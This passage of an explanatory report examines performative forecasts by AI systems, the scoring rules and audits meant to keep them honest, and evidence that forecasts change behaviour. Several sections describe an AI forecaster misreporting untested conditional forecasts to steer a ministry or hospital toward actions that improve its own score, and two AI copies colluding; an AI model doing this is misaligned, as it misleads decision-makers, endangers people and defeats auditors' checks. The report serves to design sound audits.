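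The method also fails if people can get a similar forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then putting the same question to a second oracle. Competing companies could make this mistake without noticing. If two companies each hide a random tenth of their forecasts, people can still read the second company's forecast in nine out of ten cases where the first company's is hidden. To prevent this, the companies would have to hide their forecasts on the same questions. The AI must also care only about its score on the current question, because otherwise it could use its published answers to make later questions easier.

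*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the AI's planning model. The AI works out its answer for an imagined world where nobody reads it, although people always read it in the real world. No hospital misses a warning, but the auditor never observes an outcome under the conditions the forecast describes.

### Why scoring only the chosen action rewards misreporting

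A decision-maker can instead ask for conditional forecasts, one for each action they might take. People's reaction is then part of the question. But the decision-maker takes only one action, so the auditor can score only one forecast.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how an AI could exploit its influence on decisions. Their example also works for an epidemic. Suppose vaccination has a 50% chance of containing an outbreak and travel restrictions have a 25% chance, and the health ministry always takes the action with the better forecast. If the AI reports both figures honestly, the ministry vaccinates and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the AI reports 20% for vaccination and 25% for restrictions, the ministry chooses restrictions, which halves its chance of success but improves the AI's expected score to 0.19. A calibration check would find nothing wrong, because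 the 25% forecast is accurate and nobody tests the 20% one.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will give an honest forecast for the best action.

Forecasters can have a similar motive when they know more about one action than about another. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider a manager who will hire one of two software developers and pays experts for improving the current forecasts. The forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. This expert can earn money only if the manager hires A, and so has a reason to push the forecast for B below 70%.

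### Leaving the decision partly to chance

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the decision-maker choose at random, with known probabilities, and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the ministry takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The division cancels the probabilities, so the expected total is the sum of the expected scores for both actions, whichever of them the ministry favours:

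0.9 × (score for one action ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other ÷ 0.1)

An AI that reports honestly has an expected total Brier score of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. If it instead reports 20% for vaccination, its expected score for vaccination rises to 0.34 and its total to 0.5275, so misreporting now worsens its expected total by 0.09.

Both parts of the method are necessary. If the ministry randomizes but the auditor doesn't divide the scores, the honest AI's expected score is 0.244 and the dishonest one's is 0.203, so misreporting still gives the better score. Dividing the scores without randomizing wouldn't work either, because Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy unless every action has some chance of being taken.

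The scores become very noisy when one of the actions is rare. If the ministry tries travel restrictions only 1% of the time and they happen to work, the auditor has to multiply a Brier score of 0.5625 by 100. The table shows how the noise grows for an honest AI. The last column gives the number of independent decisions needed to reduce the standard error of the average score to 0.03, a third of the penalty for misreporting.

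| Chance of choosing restrictions | Score if restrictions work | Standard deviation of the score | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.31 | 110 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 0.84 | 780 |
| 1% | 56 | 2.84 | 9,000 |

If money depends on the scores, the decision-maker's worst possible loss also grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party. The insurance protects the budget but doesn't reduce the number of decisions the auditor needs.

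A government is unlikely to choose its response to an epidemic by lottery, and it would be wrong to do so if one option were clearly disastrous. Hudson adds that decision-makers may not know the exact probability of choosing each option. Random choice is better suited to small, frequent and reversible decisions, such as which of two security checks to run on a server when both take equally little effort.

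### When the forecast works only through a recorded action

Forecasts conditional on a recorded variable, such as the action taken, can be accurate even where no single public forecast could be, but the forecast must influence the outcome only through that variable. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, require the variable to separate the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once the variable is known, the probability of the outcome is the same whatever the forecast was.

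Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of Covid-19 infections. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any single-number forecast is then wrong. But a forecaster can accurately say that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements stay true after publication. They prove that separation is the only condition that guarantees an accurate conditional forecast when we know only which variables influence which.

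Bank runs show how hard the condition can be to meet. If the recorded action is whether the central bank grants an emergency loan, a forecast can still cause a run directly by alarming depositors. Recording the withdrawals would solve this, but someone who knows the withdrawals hardly needs a forecast of the run. The record can also be too coarse. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying which dish he would order, so a forecast can still affect his meal by changing which dish he chooses. A record that contains only "travel restrictions" has the same problem if the forecast affected how strict they were.

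Ordinary proper scores can fail even if the condition holds. Suppose the ministry adopts travel restrictions if the AI gives them at least a 30% chance of success, and otherwise vaccinates. If the AI honestly forecasts 25%, the ministry vaccinates and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25. Falsely forecasting 30% leads to restrictions and a better score of 0.19, so the AI gains by misreporting the forecast that the auditor does test. Boeken and colleagues prove that no nontrivial ordinary scoring rule rewards accuracy for every way people might react.

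They find that three kinds of score still work, each under different conditions. The reweighted scores from the last section remain strictly proper if every action has some chance of being taken.

Another approach is to reward the forecaster with whatever the decision-maker gains, as Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020. If containing the outbreak is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, the AI expects a reward of 0.5 when the ministry vaccinates and 0.25 when it restricts travel, so it has no reason to recommend the worse action. But the AI could report 90% for vaccination instead of 50% and receive the same reward. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy, which must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), an honest AI expects 0.65. It expects 0.648 if it reports 40% for vaccination, and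 0.41 if it tricks the ministry into restricting travel. This approach requires the decision-maker to put a number on every outcome, which is difficult when the outcomes include deaths. Hudson also warns that such a reward can fail if the outcome affects what decision-makers want or whether they report it honestly.

The remaining approach is to score only the forecast's error and leave out how unpredictable the event was. A forecaster then gains nothing by making events easier to predict. The auditor needs several cases with the same forecast. For n cases in which people took the same action, with forecast f and observed frequency p̂, an estimate of the squared error that is right on average is

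(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

This is the reliability term of the Brier score with a correction for luck. Suppose 20 regions vaccinate after a 50% forecast, and 11 contain the outbreak. The estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0130, or about −0.01, which shows no sign of an error. After an 80% forecast, the same results would give 0.05. The method also works for forecasts that influence outcomes directly, provided an accurate forecast exists. With the reaction 0.2 + 0.5p from the last section, a report of 0% has an expected penalty of 0.04 under this method, and the accurate report of 40% has none.

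Removing the reward for steering doesn't penalize steering, however. In the bank-run example, the forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate and both get a perfect score. An AI that talks the ministry out of vaccination with a false forecast of 20% also gets a perfect score, because nobody tests that forecast.

### What the auditor has to record

To use these scores, an auditor has to record every conditional forecast before anyone acts on it, then record the action taken and the outcome. The reweighted scores also require the probability of each action. If something else influenced both the action and the outcome, the auditor has to record that too, and ask for forecasts that take it into account.

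The last requirement comes from the difference between conditional and causal forecasts. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen in the cases where people take an action, while a causal forecast predicts the action's effect. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an election. If the opposition tends to win when the economy is already bad, a bad economy next year is more likely in the cases where it wins, even if its policies do no harm.

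For example, suppose criminals have threatened 100 hospitals and left another 100 alone. Repairing the network halves the risk of a successful attack, from 40% to 20% for the threatened hospitals and from 4% to 2% for the others. If 80 of the threatened hospitals make repairs but only 20 of the others do, about 16% of the repaired hospitals will suffer an attack, compared with 11% of the unrepaired ones. An AI could truthfully report these two figures and get an excellent score, but a hospital director who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that repairs increase the risk.

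The director would get the right answer from separate forecasts for threatened and unthreatened hospitals. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI could do this for many variables at once, since forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no variables takes it little work. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works, and the answer can still be wrong if the forecasts leave out an important variable. Choosing the action by lottery avoids the problem entirely, because a lottery doesn't depend on who has received a threat.

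### Two forecasters competing for a fixed sum

Hudson shows that a decision-maker can always take the best action, without a lottery, by asking two forecasters instead of one. Each is paid the other's Brier score minus their own, so one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. A developer could add the same fixed fee to both payments.

A forecaster can't win this contest by making the world more predictable. Suppose one AI tricks the ministry into choosing travel restrictions, and both AIs gave an accurate forecast of 25% for restrictions. Both Brier scores improve by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at zero. An AI can win only by being more accurate than the other about the action the ministry takes.

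Hudson's proof also requires a suitable way of combining the forecasts. For example, the ministry could believe the more favourable forecast for each action. If the first AI gives vaccination a false 20% and the second gives it an honest 50%, the ministry still vaccinates, and the first AI expects to lose 0.09. If the first AI instead exaggerates the chance for restrictions to 80%, the ministry restricts travel and the first AI expects to lose 0.30. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither AI could do better by changing only its own report, the ministry takes the best action and both AIs report honestly on that action. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of contest has that property.

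The proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities, and it can fail if they don't. Suppose the first AI knows that the chances are 50% for vaccination and 25% for restrictions, while the second believes they are 40% and 45%. If the first AI is honest, the ministry vaccinates and the first AI expects to win 0.10² = 0.01. If it lowers its forecast for vaccination to 40%, the ministry sees 40% for vaccination and 45% for restrictions, and restricts travel. The first AI then expects to win 0.20² = 0.04. It quadruples its expected winnings by steering the ministry towards the action for which its rival's forecast is less accurate. To do this, it has to guess its rival's forecasts, which may be easy if the rival publishes them regularly.

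Hudson says unequal information is the main gap in the theory, and offers some experimental evidence that it may not matter much. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately rewarded models during training for influencing the decision. Models trained alone became more accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all the actions improved at first but then got much worse, and their users' results stopped improving. Models trained in competition kept improving on both. In one version, the two competitors were copies of a model with different parts randomly switched off, so their forecasts differed. This is a weak test of unequal information, because neither copy has information about what the other is missing.

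Two forecasters can't both gain by colluding within the contest, because their winnings add up to zero. If they agree to give vaccination 20%, either can break the agreement, report 50% and expect to win 0.09. Interests outside the contest can still make collusion worthwhile, for example if one company owns both AIs and profits from travel restrictions. Two copies of the same model might also make the same false report without any agreement.

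The contest also doesn't show whether either forecaster is any good. Two AIs that always forecast 50% both get zero, as do two perfect ones. An auditor would therefore also have to grade the forecasts by an ordinary proper score, without using that score as a reward.

### How well AIs predict the effects of actions

All the methods that use conditional forecasts assume that the AI can make good ones. According to an Astral Codex Ten post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts interviewed for the post thought that AIs were still worse at such questions than the top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test, so for now there are no published figures to support this judgement.

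The replayable Freeciv games described earlier allow a direct test of causal forecasts. Lee and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two changes, a new form of government and 500 extra gold. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to eleven kinds of change in 475 worlds. It runs each saved game with a real change, with a placebo change that should make almost no difference, and twice with no change. The second unchanged run matters because reloading a game can alter its random events.

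Most of the eleven language models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but not their size. Li and colleagues measured this with

1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects)

A model that always predicts no effect scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. In the main set of worlds, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by always predicting no effect. Random differences between runs explain only part of these low scores. They limit even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 when the researchers gave it extra tools and a manual of the game's regularities.

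The models overreacted to being told about a change, shifting their forecasts as much after a placebo as after a real change. An auditor can look for the same fault in forecasts about the real world by including an irrelevant condition, such as whether a hospital repaints its car park before an attack. If the forecast moves noticeably, the AI's answers about network repairs also deserve little trust.

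An AI with a good record on ordinary questions may still be poor at answering conditional ones. In the games, the models that best predicted how an undisturbed world would develop were not consistently the best at predicting the effects of a change. This comparison is limited because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered only a tenth of the questions, to save money. Nobody in the games reads the forecasts and acts on them, so the games can test an AI's skill at conditional forecasting but not its honesty when it would gain from a false forecast.

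## Evidence that forecasts change what people do

The more strongly people react to a performative forecast, the more it can mislead an auditor. The best evidence of such reactions comes from randomised experiments, which compare people who saw a prediction with similar people who didn't. They show that predictions can change people's choices, but most of this evidence comes from artificial games. The evidence from real epidemics, technologies and elections is weaker, because people had other reasons to act as they did.

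### An AI whose predictions came true more often

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people choose differently if they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. It used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from philosophy. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction and couldn't change what was in the boxes, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

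In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar when they believed that the contents of the second box depended on an AI's prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when they believed that the contents depended on a random wheel. In a second study with 601 people, the shares were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random generator. In a third study, people imagined situations such as deciding whether to go to another job interview after an employer had predicted whether they would. Predictions by human experts changed their answers somewhat more than predictions by an AI, so the effect isn't special to AI.

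The reason people gave up the dollar is less clear. Suppose someone treats their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted and believes the AI is right with probability p. They expect 3p dollars from taking only the second box and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both, so taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if p is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is below that threshold, and those who took one box had similar beliefs to those who took both. Some said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict.

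In the fourth study, 201 people made the same choice five times and learned the AI's prediction after each round. For 100 of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only the second box, and for the other 101, that they would take both. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although the AI never changed its predictions. The gain came from the second group, where the share taking both boxes rose from roughly half to about 69%. The first group's choices hardly changed.

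Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may have learned from the payoffs. In the group that changed, the second box was always empty, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing. Participants might have switched just as quickly if nobody had mentioned an AI. The fourth study had no group with a random generator, so it can't rule this out. The "AI" made no real predictions in any of the studies, and participants never saw a forecast before they chose.

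Naito and Shirado assigned the two predictions at random, so the predictions contained no information about the participants. Yet in the final round, about half of the people predicted to take one box did so, compared with 31% of those predicted to take both. An auditor who saw only these figures would wrongly conclude that the AI could tell who would take one box and who would take both.

### Election odds and the decision to vote

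In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people react to stated probabilities. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting for one's team cost $1. Members of the winning team gained $2, and those on the losing team lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, participants saw their team's expected share of the vote and its chance of winning. They believed these figures came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had drawn them at random.

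People voted less often when the odds were lopsided. Moving the chance of winning 20 percentage points away from 50%, to 70% for example, reduced voting by 3.4 points (95% interval from 1.8 to 5.1). Moving it 40 points away reduced voting by 6.9 points. Changes in the expected share of the vote had no detectable effect. Because the odds were random, this is good evidence that they changed people's decisions, at least in a game with small stakes.

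Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the odds affected people differently depending on whether their team was ahead or behind. If both sides lose the same share of their voters, the leader still wins, so these findings are not yet evidence that forecasts change who wins. A forecast can make the favourite lose only if it discourages the favourite's supporters more than the opponent's. Suppose 5,200 people support the favourite, 4,800 support the opponent, and 60% of each group would normally vote. The favourite wins by 3,120 votes to 2,880. If a forecast giving the favourite a 90% chance of winning reduces turnout by 6.9 percentage points among the favourite's supporters only, the favourite loses by 2,761 votes to 2,880. Westwood and colleagues suggest that something similar may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning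 audiences.

Misreading the odds may contribute to the effect. In a survey experiment with 4,151 people, those who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote on average. Those who read the equivalent vote share, 55%, expected 56.5%. About 93% said they would vote, whichever forecast they had seen. An auditor who only asks people whether a forecast would affect them could therefore miss an effect that appears once acting requires giving something up.

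Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. But exit polls remove nearly all doubt about the result, unlike a forecast made weeks earlier. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) asked people how close they thought the 2010 elections for US governors would be, before and after showing them different polls. Westwood and colleagues list this study among the field experiments that found no effect on turnout, but note that some of these experiments used postcards, which recipients may never have read.

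### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

In medicine, a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts by determining who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards. Its main example is radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiation. A hospital that reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival will therefore withhold it from those it would help most.

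Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and has always treated everybody. After six months, 40% of the first group and 70% of the second are alive. A model trained on these records forecasts 40% and 70%. To spare patients the side effects, the hospital now treats only those with a forecast above 50%. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%, while survival in the other group stays at 70%, so the new policy has caused 20 additional deaths.

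If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will forecast 20% survival for the patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors will keep withholding treatment, and 20% of these patients will survive. The forecast will then be a fixed point, exactly matching the survival rate it leads to, even though treatment would have doubled the patients' chances.

A helpful model can look worse after deployment. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% risk of a heart attack for each of 100 people and a 10% risk for each of another 100, and nobody has previously taken a preventive drug. Doctors now give the drug to the first group, which halves their risk to 15%. The table compares the results with and without the drug, using the original forecasts in both cases. A higher AUC means the forecasts better separate people who have heart attacks from those who don't.

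| | Deaths or heart attacks | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, before the model | 90 | 0.65 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Radiotherapy, after | 110 | 0.75 | 0.205 | 0.100 |
| Heart drug, before the model | 40 | 0.66 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Heart drug, after | 25 | 0.56 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

The AUC rises for the model whose use causes patient deaths and falls for the one whose use protects patients. The Brier score improves for both models and the expected calibration error worsens for both, so an auditor can't use either measure to decide which model to keep.

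Good calibration after deployment can be a warning sign for a hospital that bought a model to save lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as before, or they changed treatment only where the change had no effect. Worse calibration suggests that something has changed, but the cause could be a benefit, a harm or a different mix of patients. The retrained radiotherapy model is even more dangerous, because a calibration check on the new records would show nothing wrong.

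Whether the AUC rose or fell can help an auditor identify harm if the auditor also knows how doctors treated patients before. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients who are forecast to do well. Under the assumptions of van Amsterdam and colleagues, a rise in the AUC then means harm. These assumptions are restrictive, since they require that the model uses a single yes/no feature, that the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

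The study used simulations instead of patient data. Some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the simulated treatments helped on average. The problem can therefore arise with ordinary treatments, but the simulations don't show how often it does. Risk forecasts could cause it too. If an AI forecasts that a clinic in a war zone is unlikely to stay open, donors may send their money elsewhere, and the clinic may close as a result.

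### Would people have acted anyway?

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected about 550,000 Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. By that date, the two countries had reported about 19,000. The projection assumed no additional interventions and no changes in people's behaviour. In fact, there were additional interventions and people changed their behaviour, so the low number of cases doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

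The gap between 550,000 and 19,000 doesn't show that the projection saved lives either. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency in August, and President Obama had announced a military mission to help Liberia a week before the projection came out. People in the affected countries also had their own reasons to avoid infection. Officials may have known the estimate before its publication, and it may have brought in more money or brought it sooner. But the projection could also have been far too high even if nobody had done more, since it extended a period of exponential growth. We can't determine from the gap how much each of these explanations contributed.

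Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, may be the best-known forecast that people tried to fulfil. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how it began as an observation and became a shared plan. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline in its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate research and investment. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match its pace.

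This mechanism is plausible because a chipmaker gains little from a new design if the machines to make it aren't ready, so a common timetable is valuable even if the date is somewhat arbitrary. But chipmakers would have competed to make better chips without the forecast, and no forecast could have made them do the physically impossible. Moore's remark is an expert insider's judgement rather than a measurement. To find out how much the forecast mattered, we would need to know how fast chips would have improved without a common target. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of advanced AI can also attract money and talent and so speed up its arrival, but they don't estimate by how much.

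### Market prices that everybody can see

Prediction-market prices could be especially influential because people know that others see them too. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a price can become a focal point, something people coordinate on because they expect others to do so. A donor may stop supporting a candidate whose price has collapsed, even without trusting the market, because the donor expects other donors to leave.

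The main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential election. The probability of his withdrawal implied by prices on the prediction market Polymarket rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew on 21 July. But donors and party leaders had also watched the debate, read the polls and talked to one another. Nechepurenko acknowledges that existing research can't separate the market's influence from these other influences, and calls the size of the effect an open question.

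Nechepurenko also proposes an index to predict which price movements will influence people. It combines how long a movement lasts, how much traders agree on its direction, and how widely the trading is spread among them. The published values are partly guesswork, because Nechepurenko judged the second input qualitatively and assumed a moderate value for the third. They also come from the contract on a Trump victory, not the one on Biden's withdrawal. The price of the Trump contract jumped by 11 points after the debate and then mostly fell back. Without data on how donors or journalists responded, the index remains an untested hypothesis.

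The failed forecasts of 2016 are also weak evidence that forecasts change behaviour. Bookmakers' odds implied about a 75% chance that Britain would vote to remain in the European Union, and forecasts in mid-October gave Clinton an 84% to 90% chance of winning. These figures may have made the favourites' supporters complacent, as Nechepurenko suggests. But they may also have been too high from the start, or they may have been reasonable and the less likely outcome happened.

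A better test would use a forecast that changed for reasons unrelated to the event. Westwood and colleagues describe a near example. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House, because its program drew biased conclusions from partial vote counts. The Republicans' price on the prediction market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The timing suggests traders reacted to the faulty forecast, but they could see the same partial counts and may have made the same mistake on their own.

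### Measuring a forecast's influence

The most reliable way to measure a forecast's influence is to decide at random who receives it. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives a random subset of care-givers access to the model. The difference in patient outcomes between care-givers with and without access shows whether the model helped. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable because other policies may have changed at the same time.

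Hiding some forecasts at random, which the last section described as a way to keep an AI honest, can also show how much difference the forecasts make. Suppose 10% of hospitals suffer a cyberattack if they don't get the AI's forecast, and 4% if they do. To detect this difference with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, an auditor needs about 280 hospitals in each group. If the risks are 1% and 0.4%, the auditor needs about 3,000 in each.

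Hospitals that get a forecast may also warn their neighbours, which would hide part of the effect. The auditor can prevent this by assigning whole regions to each group, but the trial then needs more hospitals because those in the same region tend to have similar outcomes. With ten hospitals per region and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed per group rises from 280 to about 530.

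Testing whether people act on a forecast takes far fewer hospitals. If 30% of hospitals repair their networks without the forecast and 60% do so with it, about 40 hospitals in each group are enough to detect the difference. This test doesn't show whether the repairs prevent attacks, but an auditor who finds no change in behaviour has much less reason to worry that the forecasts affect the outcomes they predict.

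An auditor has to show people different forecasts to learn how their reaction depends on the number. Giving hospitals made-up forecasts would be wrong, but the auditor could instead use two AI systems, which often give different forecasts, and show each hospital one of the two at random. Suppose one system forecasts a 5% risk of attack and the other 15%, and attacks follow in 8% of the hospitals that saw the lower figure and 6% of those that saw the higher one. Raising the forecast by 10 percentage points then lowers the risk by 2 points.

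The auditor also needs a log. In *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026) propose recording the model version, the forecast, the rule that turns forecasts into actions, the action taken, the circumstances (including any human decision to override the rule) and the outcome. For a published forecast, the auditor should also record who saw it and when. Without such a log, an attack that a warning prevented looks like a false alarm. If a developer retrains the AI on that apparent false alarm, the AI will learn to give lower forecasts in similar cases, and hospitals may stop making the repairs that kept them safe.

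Xie and colleagues stress that a log alone can't show what an action achieved, because it doesn't record what would have happened without the action. Comparing hospitals that chose to read the forecast with those that didn't would not solve this problem, since hospitals that already fear an attack are more likely to read it.

Random disclosure is impossible for some of the most important forecasts, such as a public warning of a war between two countries. An auditor could instead ask officials to write down their plans before opening the forecast, then compare those plans with what they do. This would show whether they changed their plans, although other news might have caused the change.

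*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the main challenges for AI forecasting. None of the experiments described above measured how a deployed AI system's forecasts of wars, epidemics or cyberattacks influenced people. The Mantic co-founder's remark about financial markets is a developer's impression, not a measurement. Companies that sell forecasts are well placed to measure this influence, because they know which customers received which forecast and could delay some less urgent forecasts at random.
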